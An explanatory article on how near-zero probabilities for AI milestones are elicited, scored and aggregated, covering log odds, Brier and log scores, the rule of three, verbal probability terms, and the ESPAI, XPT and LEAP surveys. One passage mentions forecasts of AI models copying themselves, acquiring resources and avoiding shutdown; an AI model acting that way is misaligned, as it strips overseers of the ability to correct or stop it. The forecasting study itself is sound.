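# Near-zero probabilities in forecasts of AI milestones: how they are collected, combined and tested

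## What does a near-zero forecast claim, and how can it be tested?

In a probability forecast, a forecaster expresses how likely they think an event is as a number between 0 and 1, usually written as a percentage. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often concern milestones, which may be capabilities, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, or effects of AI, with human extinction as the extreme case. Forecasters give many of these events a near-zero probability, meaning about 5% or less, and some people answer exactly 0.

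Someone who gives an event a 2% chance is claiming that about one in fifty of the events they rate this way will happen. If the event happens, that is evidence against the forecast, but it would refute only a forecast of exactly 0. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in 2022, superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) gave a 2.3% probability to the olympiad gold that AI systems achieved in July 2025. That one result cannot settle whether the forecast was poor or the forecasters were unlucky.

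Most public forecasts about AI come from four kinds of instrument:

- A survey asks a chosen group, usually AI researchers, for probabilities or dates, often without scoring the answers afterwards.
- A tournament puts a fixed set of questions to its participants and scores them as the outcomes become known, often for prizes.
- A forecasting platform, such as Metaculus, collects probabilities online from anyone who signs up, combines them and keeps each person's score.
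- A prediction market lets people trade shares that pay out if the event happens, so that the price can serve as a probability.

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets are easy to confuse. Metaculus' *FAQ* explains that a platform's users state a probability directly, while traders in a market only buy or sell when they think the current price is wrong.

### Odds and log odds

Percentages make small probabilities look more alike than they are. Probabilities of 1% and 0.1% differ by less than one percentage point, but the first is ten times the second. Odds show this difference more clearly. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

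| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.9 |
| 0 | 0 | minus infinity |

On the log-odds scale, the step from 10% to 1% is about as long as the step from 1% to 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, a person who learns something new should multiply the old odds by the probability of the new evidence if the event is going to happen, divided by its probability if the event is not. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so equal distances in log odds correspond to equal amounts of evidence. Going from 10% to 1% takes evidence that divides the odds by 11, and going from 1% to 0.1% takes evidence that divides them by about 10. A respondent who writes 0.1% instead of 1% because both feel like "basically no" has claimed a good deal of extra knowledge, perhaps without noticing.

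Zero is infinitely far down the scale, so no finite amount of evidence can lower a forecast to it. Nor can any evidence raise a forecast of zero, since any factor times zero is still zero. Statisticians therefore advise against forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 for anything that is not a matter of logic. MacKay (2025) recounts in *Who has the best probabilities?* that they call this advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish army to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

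### Calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual check is to sort past forecasts into bins by probability and compare each bin's stated probability with the share of its events that happened.

Bin width matters a great deal near zero. MacKay illustrates the method with five bins, the lowest of which covers 0 to 20% and represents a forecast of 10%. Bins that wide may be adequate for football matches, but for AI milestones they would group forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 15% together, and the chart could fail to show that a forecaster's lowest probabilities were wrong by a factor of ten. Narrower bins solve this problem, but each holds fewer forecasts.

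A good overall record can also hide a poor one at the extremes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that forecasts of quantities such as rainfall, which give a probability for each part of a range of values, can pass the standard calibration checks and still misjudge rare, extreme values. These results do not cover yes-or-no questions. But many AI questions ask for a date or a benchmark score, and the near-zero probability is then the tail of the forecast distribution.

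### Two ways to score a small number

Calibration describes a collection of forecasts. To score a single forecast, forecasters mostly use the Brier score or the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

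Take two people who forecast the same event, one at 1% and the other at 0.1%.

| Forecast | Brier, event fails | Brier, event happens | Log, event fails | Log, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |

If the event doesn't happen, both people score almost perfectly under either rule. If it does happen, their Brier scores are almost equally bad, but their log scores differ by 2.3 points.

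The Brier score and the log score are both "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. They differ in how heavily they penalize errors near zero. Under the Brier score, the expected loss is the square of the gap between the probability someone believes and the one they enter. Someone who believes 1% but enters 0.1% can expect to lose 0.000081, while someone who believes 50% but enters 60% can expect to lose 0.01, over a hundred times as much. Under the log score, the expected losses are about 0.014 and 0.020, which are of similar size. A forecaster with limited time who wants a good Brier score therefore has almost no reason to work out whether an event deserves 1% or 0.1%, and would gain more by working on the questions near 50%.

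The Brier score can even favour a forecast of zero for an event that is possible. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. If one forecaster says 1 in 400 and another says the event is impossible, the second gets the better Brier score on average, because 0 is closer to 0.001 than 0.0025 is. Jewson thinks this is absurd and wants meteorologists to replace the Brier score with one based on likelihood (the log score is one example).

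A drawback of the log score is that a forecast of 0 for something that happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can repair the record. This is one reason platforms limit the probabilities people can enter. Even without zeros, a few surprises can decide a whole ranking. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) suggest choosing a scoring rule based on how the forecast will be used. They say the log score is probably the better choice where overconfidence may put lives at risk, as in an alarm system. The same reasoning applies to AI catastrophes, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% may change what a government ought to do.

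Neither rule encourages honest forecasts if only the winner gets a prize. A forecaster who is behind near the end has a better chance of winning by gambling on extreme probabilities than by reporting a sincere belief. MacKay saw this in the World Cup contests that his mathematics department runs. After a switch to log scores, some players gave a single outcome a probability of 100% towards the end, were wrong, and finished with a score of minus infinity.

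### How many cases a test takes

Suppose a forecaster has given a low probability to n independent events and none has happened. If each event had a true probability p, the probability of none occurring would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. Doctors know this formula as the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, who warned against taking a run of operations without complications as proof of safety.

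Under the rule, supporting a claim of "5% or less" takes about 60 events, none of which happens. Supporting "1% or less" takes about 300, and "0.1% or less" about 3,000. Even these numbers are optimistic, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 1% every time would usually fail the test with 300 events. If the true rate is exactly 1%, three of the 300 should happen on average, and the chance of none is only 5%.

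The bound is not a best guess, though. After 30 events with no occurrences it is 10%, but few people would conclude that the next event has a 10% chance. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for a Bayesian estimate, which combines the count with what people already know about the event. They also warn that starting from supposed ignorance does not give a unique answer. Two standard ways of expressing ignorance give estimates of about 3% and 1.6% after those 30 events, because with so little data the estimate depends heavily on the prior judgement.

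Telling two small probabilities apart is even harder. Serafini and colleagues considered experiments with 10,000 cases, a true rate of 0.1% and a rival forecast one third as large. They calculated that the Brier score would fail to separate the two forecasts with 95% confidence in 79% of such experiments, and the log score in 70%. The difficulty is that only the rare events that happen provide strong evidence. When comparing forecasts of 0.1% and 1%, each non-occurrence favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.009, while each occurrence favours the higher one by a factor of 10, so it takes about 250 non-occurrences to balance one occurrence.

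It is a mistake to test near-zero forecasts only on the events that occurred. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated an ideal forecaster and an alarmist who always predicted values far too high. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the alarmist's was 2.51. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the alarmist's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35. A list of AI breakthroughs that experts had called very unlikely has the same flaw unless it also counts the unlikely events that did not happen.

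### Why AI questions are hard to test

AI forecasting has far fewer than 300 independent cases. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, concludes that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which produced the olympiad forecast above, brought together 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022. When the Forecasting Research Institute reported on the tournament's short-run accuracy, only 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, and most of those were about subjects other than AI, such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

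The AI questions are also correlated. The XPT asked about three language-model benchmarks and the olympiad, and AI did better than forecasters had expected on all four. Much the same advances in language models probably explain all four results, so anyone who misjudged the general pace was likely to be wrong on every question. The rule of three assumes that questions are independent. If 300 questions fall into 30 groups of ten, and the questions in each group always resolve the same way, they amount to 30 cases, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 10%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a partial remedy for tournaments, where changing the weight of highly correlated questions makes the contest fairer but adds no new evidence.

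Testing a forecast also requires waiting for its question to resolve. A question about a benchmark score at the end of next year will have an answer soon, provided that its resolution criteria (the written rules that decide whether the event counts as having happened) are clear. If they turn out to be unclear, the question may drop out of the record, since Metaculus does not score questions that it annuls or resolves as ambiguous.

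Questions with distant deadlines introduce a subtler bias. A question about whether something will happen before 2040 can resolve Yes on any day before then, but it usually can't resolve No until 2040 arrives. Until then, the resolved questions include too large a share of Yes results, so a simple count makes low forecasts look worse than they are. Metaculus corrects for this in its scoring by averaging over a question's planned life and entering zeros for the time after an early resolution. Anyone who counts results by hand has to make a similar correction.

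A forecast about human extinction by 2100 can't be fully scored until that year, when most of today's forecasters will be dead, and nobody could score it if the extinction happened. The natural alternative is to trust the long-range views of people who do well on short-range questions, but the XPT so far gives little support for this. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The next wave of XPT questions resolves in 2030, which will allow a comparison with accuracy over eight years, still much less than the period the extinction forecasts cover.

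## When people call an event unlikely, do they treat it as impossible?

A forecast of exactly 0 is hard to judge without knowing what the forecaster meant. People answer 0%, or give a flat "no", for at least four reasons, only one of which is that they believe the event is impossible.

### Four meanings of zero

Some events are logically or physically impossible. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop running. Anyone asked whether an AI system will do this by 2030, or even by 2300, can safely answer 0.

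More often, people who say "no" mean "not by this date". In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project that brought together 22 people with opposed views on AI. The sceptics put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the worried group put it at 25%. When the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, such as AI causing the human population to fall by half, the sceptics said 30% and the worried group 40%. The wider set of outcomes explains part of the sceptics' increase. The sceptics also gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains, so their 0.1% did not rest on a belief that powerful AI is impossible.

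Other people say "no" because they think the chance is too small to bother with. Fortune (2023) reported that the investor Vinod Khosla considered existential risk from sentient AI "not worthy of conversation" and preferred to discuss more practical dangers, such as China using AI bots to influence individual voters. This is a judgement about priorities, and is as consistent with a probability of one in a thousand as with one in a billion. People with this attitude may also be missing from the data. When Karger was recruiting superforecasters for the XPT, three told him that they didn't think the risks were real and would rather do something else, such as crossword puzzles. In a related survey, some members of the public chose the lowest number on a list of example probabilities, whatever it was. Karger thinks they may just have meant that the risk was very low.

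Finally, a forecaster may expect something dramatic to happen but doubt that it will meet the resolution criteria. The XPT counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, pointed out that 99.99994% of the population would have to die. An AI catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive, and the question would resolve No. The tournament's experts gave AI a 12% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction, while the superforecasters gave 2% and 0.38%. The extinction figure therefore leaves out most of the danger these forecasters saw in AI.

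### What "unlikely" means in numbers

Words are even easier to misunderstand. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the research on superforecasters, says in Hidden Brain's *Guessing Games* that people take "distinct possibility" to mean anything from about 20% to about 80%. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, tried to solve this problem in 1964 by attaching numbers to phrases. He wanted "almost certainly not" to mean about 7%, give or take five percentage points, and reserved 0% for impossibility.

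Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers will follow it. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very unlikely" as a chance below 10%. Readers tended to choose numbers closer to 50%. Intensifiers are unreliable too. In *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, respondents gave "improbable" a median rating of 10 and "extremely improbable" a median of 6. But the mean was higher for "extremely improbable" (15.2) than for "improbable" (14.1), so at least a few people must have given the stronger phrase a very high rating.

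When studies ask people to translate "unlikely" and "improbable" into numbers, people give values of 10% to 30%. In *Improbable outcomes*, Teigen, Juanchich and Riege (2013) instead examined which outcomes people would describe with these words. Participants in five studies completed or evaluated statements about "improbable" outcomes, and they most often linked the words to outcomes with a frequency of 0%.

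A later review by Teigen, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, explains the method with an example about batteries. Suppose 100 batteries in a test last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. People say that a battery "will" last 1.5 hours, the minimum, and that it "can" last 3.5 hours, the maximum. They choose 2.5 hours as the "likely" duration, even if few batteries last exactly that long. Based on the 2013 findings, people asked for an "improbable" duration would usually choose one that no battery in the test had reached.

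Speakers use "unlikely" for things that have never happened, while listeners take it to mean a chance of perhaps one in five. This doesn't mean that speakers think such things are impossible. By the rule of three, a duration that none of 100 batteries reached could still have a probability of up to about 3%. This use of "unlikely" is a particular problem for AI milestones, because a milestone is normally something that no AI system has done before. Its past frequency is 0% whether it is a year away or a century away, so a researcher who calls it "unlikely" may mean only that it hasn't happened yet.

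Young children seem to confuse the improbable with the impossible. In 2007 the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children aged four to eight, and a group of adults, whether extraordinary events could happen in real life. The children agreed with the adults that impossible events could not happen, but they often said the same of merely improbable ones, such as finding an alligator under the bed. Shtulman and Carey suggested that children who can't imagine how an event could come about take this as evidence that it can't. Adults judge such events better, but they may find it just as hard to imagine how an event involving an unfamiliar technology could come about. Tetlock thinks many adults are also drawn to what 80,000 Hours calls a "folk probability" with only three levels: impossible, possible and certain.

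### How often "impossible" events happen

The best-known evidence on adults comes from Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Over about 20 years, he collected forecasts from 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. According to David Epstein's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), 15% of the events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible took place. More than a quarter of their "sure things" did not happen. A review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* puts the figure at about 27%.

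The study's rating scale affects what the 15% means. As Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position, and experts rated each from 0 to 10, with ratings that added up to 10. An expert who used whole numbers and thought an outcome had a 4% chance had to rate it 0. Rounding could therefore explain a failure rate of up to 5%, but not 15%. But the published summaries do not separate "impossible" from "nearly impossible". If "nearly impossible" included ratings of 1, which stand for about 10%, the experts' error was smaller than it sounds.

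The three outcomes in each set were also all fairly plausible. Collins reports an objection by the economist Bryan Caplan that the experts had no chance to do well on "dumb" questions, such as whether GDP would grow by a million per cent. If they had been able to reject many absurd outcomes, far fewer than 15% of their "impossible" events would have happened. The experts' zeros did contain some information, because an outcome picked at random from each set would have happened a third of the time. The 15% therefore applies to plausible political outcomes that experts dismissed, and it would be a mistake to apply it to human extinction from AI or any other event of a very different kind.

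*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) divides the experts into "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who drew on many sources and doubted themselves more. The hedgehogs were far more likely to call something "certain" or "impossible", and they did worse than random guessing, while the foxes did somewhat better than it. If AI researchers are similar, which nobody has shown, the exact zeros in a survey deserve less weight than the other answers.

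### Researchers who said "never"

Tetlock's experts often remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events that later happened. It is therefore safest to use statements with a date on them when checking researchers' claims that something was impossible for AI.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat every human player. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM machine that only played chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter had labelled his prediction a speculation, but it was specific enough for this result to show clearly that he was wrong.

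Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar claim about language models in January 2022. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object resting on a table will move when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. By the spring of 2023, OpenAI's models were correctly answering that the object would move. LeCun's example may have been in their training data, but in that case they still learned the answer from text.

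Predicting that an event won't happen by a given date can be much more accurate than predicting that it will never happen. In 1968 the Scottish chess champion David Levy bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 but lost a match to the program Deep Thought in 1989, so a prediction that no program would ever beat him would have been wrong.

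These cases show that well-informed people have mistaken something difficult for something impossible. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because people who collect failed predictions don't record the "never" statements that haven't been proved wrong. Waiting can't prove a "never" statement right either, so confirming one would take a proof like Turing's.

### Should a forecast ever be 0?

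Cromwell's rule matters even for forecasts that look identical, because no evidence can raise a probability of 0. Suppose one person gives an event a probability of 0 and another gives it one in a million. Both would write 0% on most forms. Both then see six independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. The second person should now give the event a probability of about 50%, while the first should still give it 0.

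The AI sceptics in Karger's project gave about a 1% chance that, by 2030, an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They said that if this happened, their estimate of the risk from AI would rise from 0.1% to 1%. They could not consistently have said that their estimate would rise if it had started at 0.

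An argument that a milestone is impossible may also be wrong. If a researcher is 99% sure of such an argument, and would give the milestone a 10% chance if the argument failed, the overall probability is at least 1% × 10%, or 0.1%. Tetlock found that experts rarely make this calculation. According to Collins, they almost always worked out the odds as though their own interpretation of the world was correct.

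One reply to Cromwell's rule is that some outcomes are impossible. The maximum score at the mathematics olympiad is 42, so the probability that an AI system will score 43 is 0, and giving it 1% out of humility would be an error. Most advocates of the rule would accept this, but they might add that a forecast on a platform is strictly about how the question will resolve, and an administrator can always resolve it incorrectly.

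When there are many possibilities, people who refuse to rule any out can also give probabilities that add up to more than 1. Tetlock asked experts to estimate the chance that Canada would break up, first as a simple question and then divided into many detailed scenarios. Their probabilities for the simple question added up to 1. Each scenario seemed to deserve a few per cent when they considered it alone, so the probabilities for the scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the open-minded experts he called foxes.

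Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, argue that if nobody can dismiss any risk as too improbable, anyone with a worst-case story can block new technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. This is a good reason to ignore some risks when making decisions, but not to record their probability as 0, because a government can record a probability of one in a million and still decide to do nothing.

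People don't strictly follow Bayes' rule, so someone who said 0 can still admit the mistake and start again. But Tetlock's results suggest that very confident people are slow to do so. When events surprised the experts he studied, the foxes changed their views by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and the more confident hedgehogs by only 19%.

### When "not zero" becomes 15%

Morris describes how people tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible, then overestimate its probability once someone asks them to think about it.

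Karger's example is an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, on the podcast Hard Fork (The New York Times, *Personalized GPTs Are Here + F.T.C. Chair Lina Khan on A.I. Competition*, 10 November 2023). In Karger's paraphrase, the interviewer asked Khan how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and she replied that she had to be an optimist, so she would err towards lower risk. When asked whether that meant zero, she said, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

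That is five times the XPT experts' estimate and about 40 times the superforecasters'. It is also higher than the estimates of many people who publicly worry about AI. In March of that year, Astral Codex Ten (2023) listed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at 2% and the philosopher William MacAskill at 3%. Khan's optimistic figure was in the middle of the 10–20% range it gave for Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on preventing AI catastrophes.

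Karger takes the answer as a sign that very smart people can be badly calibrated about low probabilities. Khan may have believed 15% and considered it low for a subject on which others say 50% or 90%. But 15% is also well within the 10–30% range people give when they translate "unlikely" into a number. She may have had only the word in mind until the interviewer pressed her for a figure.

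## How do expert surveys and tournaments collect very small probabilities?

Lina Khan came up with her 15% on the spot. Researchers who collect such numbers systematically choose whom to ask, what kind of answer to request and what to offer in return, and these choices affect the very small probabilities they collect. Many of the expert forecasts that people quote about AI come from three projects. The research group AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a repeated survey of machine-learning researchers. The XPT and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) come from the Forecasting Research Institute.

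| | ESPAI | XPT | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,778 AI researchers (2023) | 169 experts and superforecasters | About 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public |
| Time | About 16 minutes | June to October 2022 | Regular surveys since June 2025 |
| Incentive | $50 for taking part | Scores for forecasts, prizes for good explanations | A record of each person's accuracy |

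### Who answers ESPAI

AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 its leader, Katja Grace, wrote in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in January 2026. The fullest published analysis covers the 2022 and 2023 waves.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 the team contacted about 4,271 authors, and 738 (17%) responded. In 2023 it expanded to six venues and contacted 20,066 people. Of these, 2,778 answered at least one question, which was 15% of those with working addresses.

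The invitations described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to give people with strong views on catastrophe less reason to join or refuse. In a 2023 pilot, the team offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Respondents are paid for taking part, but nobody scores their answers, so a researcher who enters 0% for something she thinks has a 0.5% chance faces no penalty. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked only for "current best guesses".

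### Asking for a probability or for a year

One of the survey's main milestones is "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team randomly assigns each respondent one of two ways of answering. In the fixed-years framing, people give the probability that the milestone will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For other milestones the last period is 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey that the team kept for consistency.) In the fixed-probabilities framing, people say how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

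Only the fixed-years framing lets respondents state a near-zero probability. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the lowest probability on the form is 10%, so a sceptic can express doubt only by naming a distant year. If a respondent says the chance will reach 10% in 30 years, we can't tell whether they would put the chance within the next five years at 1% or 0.001%.

The two framings also produce different forecasts. In 2023, people who named years gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while the answers of people who stated probabilities implied 34 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows a similar gap at lower probabilities in the raw answers. People asked when the chance would reach 10% gave a median of 5 years, while those asked for the probability within 10 years gave a median of 10%.

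### Fitting a curve to three answers

To combine the two framings, the team needs a curve for each person showing how the probability rises over time. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves often applied to waiting times. The probability starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, and two numbers determine how steeply and how soon. A computer looks for the two numbers that minimize

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

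where each p is a probability from the respondent's answers and each q is the curve's probability for the same year. The team then averages everyone's curves, year by year. In 2023 the average curve for high-level machine intelligence reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points exactly, but usually not three, so the fitted curve has to miss some of a respondent's answers. Minimizing the squared differences determines which ones it misses, and squaring has the same weakness here as in the Brier score. Replacing a respondent's 10% with 1% adds the same squared error as replacing 50% with 41%, although the first change divides the odds by 11 and the second by only 1.4.

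Adamczewski found that the worst-fitting curves fit two answers well but miss the third, which was always the one at 10% or 90%. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777.

He tried two fixes, replacing the squared differences with a logarithmic penalty, as in the log score, and replacing the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the average curve much, so the 2047 date does not depend much on using the gamma distribution.

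This is weaker evidence about small probabilities, because an average over hundreds of people hardly moves when one person's probability for a given year changes from 1% to 0.01%. The average can therefore stay the same even if the fitting distorts many low answers. It also doesn't show how far apart people are. Adamczewski combined the question about all tasks with a similar one about all occupations, and found that a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, while another quarter gave it more than 60%.

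### What happens to 0% and "never"

Zeros are common in the raw data. The question about occupations asks when machines will be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people, which ESPAI calls "full automation of labor". These were the 2023 answers in the fixed-years framing:

| Period | 15th percentile | Median | Mean | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0% | 0% | 6% | 10% |
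| 20 years | 0% | 2% | 12% | 30% |
| 50 years | 0% | 10% | 25% | 60% |

About half or more of the respondents gave full automation a zero probability within ten years, and roughly one in seven or more gave it a zero probability within 50 years.

A gamma curve is above zero for every future date, so it can't reproduce a 0% answer exactly. If a respondent gave the three median answers, 0%, 2% and 10%, the best-fitting curve would put the probability at ten years between 0.4% and 0.5%. That figure goes into the average instead of the 0% the respondent typed. Someone who typed 0% three times gets a curve that is practically flat at zero.

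In the fixed-probabilities framing, sceptics answer "never" or "infinity". The team converted these answers to 100 million years for the 2023 survey, and to the largest number of years any other respondent had given for the 2022 survey. The conversion makes a simple average of years useless. The mean wait for a 10% chance of full automation was about 508,000 years, while the median was 40. At 100 million years each, one "never" in every 200 answers is enough to produce that mean. But the team averages probability curves rather than years, so each "never" just adds another curve close to zero. Grace and colleagues report that their analysis was insensitive to the exact number of years substituted.

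The conversion can still misrepresent what a respondent believes. A person who thinks a milestone has a 5% chance of ever happening should answer "never" when asked for the year in which the chance reaches 10%. The fitted curve then gives a probability of almost 0 for the next few centuries, although a person who answers "never" could believe the chance is anything below 10%.

Data cleaning can also raise small answers. When respondents typed text with an obvious numerical meaning, the team kept the number, so "<20" became 20. The same rule would turn a probability of "<1" into 1.

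### ESPAI's extinction questions

For catastrophes, the survey asks for probabilities directly, without fitting a curve. One question asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 the team added questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version asks about AI advances in general, and another about people's inability to control AI. A third, added in 2023, asks about AI advances within the next 100 years. Each respondent that year received one of the three at random. The means come from AI Impacts' results page for 2022 and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

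| Question | Year | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2022 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2023 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 2023 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 2023 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 2023 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

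In 2016 the median for an "extremely bad" outcome was also 5%, with a mean of 9%.

Respondents' answers varied widely around the well-known 5% median. In 2022, 25% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of 0%, while nearly half gave it at least 10%. For 2023, the published figures give only an upper limit on the share who answered 0%. That limit is 36%, because 64% of respondents gave non-zero probabilities to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes.

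The means are also hard to reconcile. The question about extremely bad outcomes should get higher probabilities than the questions about extinction, because extinction is one such outcome and people answering it must assume that very powerful AI will exist. Yet in 2023 its mean was the lowest of the four questions. One possible reason is that people answer it by dividing 100% among five outcomes, which reminds them how much probability they want to give to the other four outcomes.

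### How the XPT worked

The XPT took months rather than minutes. Its 169 participants must have been 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's summary, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives those two numbers the other way round, but it also reports AI risk forecasts from 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part. Many of the experts worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general, and only about 30 AI experts answered the questions about AI catastrophe.

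The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts along the way, and each team wrote a summary of its reasoning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of discussion neither experts nor superforecasters had "materially moved the other's views".

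For the questions on catastrophe and extinction, participants gave separate probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They could enter extremely small numbers. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so at least half of them entered that number or less.

Because the organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and the closest predictions score best. The idea is that people who think hard about a question will better predict the conclusions of others who have done the same. Hadshar cites evidence that good reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this holds for long-range ones.

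Reciprocal scoring has a particular weakness near zero, since it rewards people for predicting the group's numbers whether or not those numbers are right. If everyone in a group rounds 0.1% up to 1%, the best prediction of the group's answer is 1%. In the XPT, people with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe. This may not be a reason to give the lower estimates more weight, because the superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting other superforecasters and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so they may have known what the others would say.

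### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to survey LEAP's panel monthly for three years. When the institute introduced LEAP, the panel's experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute reweights to match the US population. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute intends to track who is most accurate as the questions resolve.

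Answer formats vary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question asked panelists to divide their probability among levels of a scale of technological impact, where Level 8 is comparable to electricity and Level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave Level 10 by 2040 a probability of 11%. Most experts may have answered about 11%, or a large majority may have answered 0 while a small minority were nearly certain.

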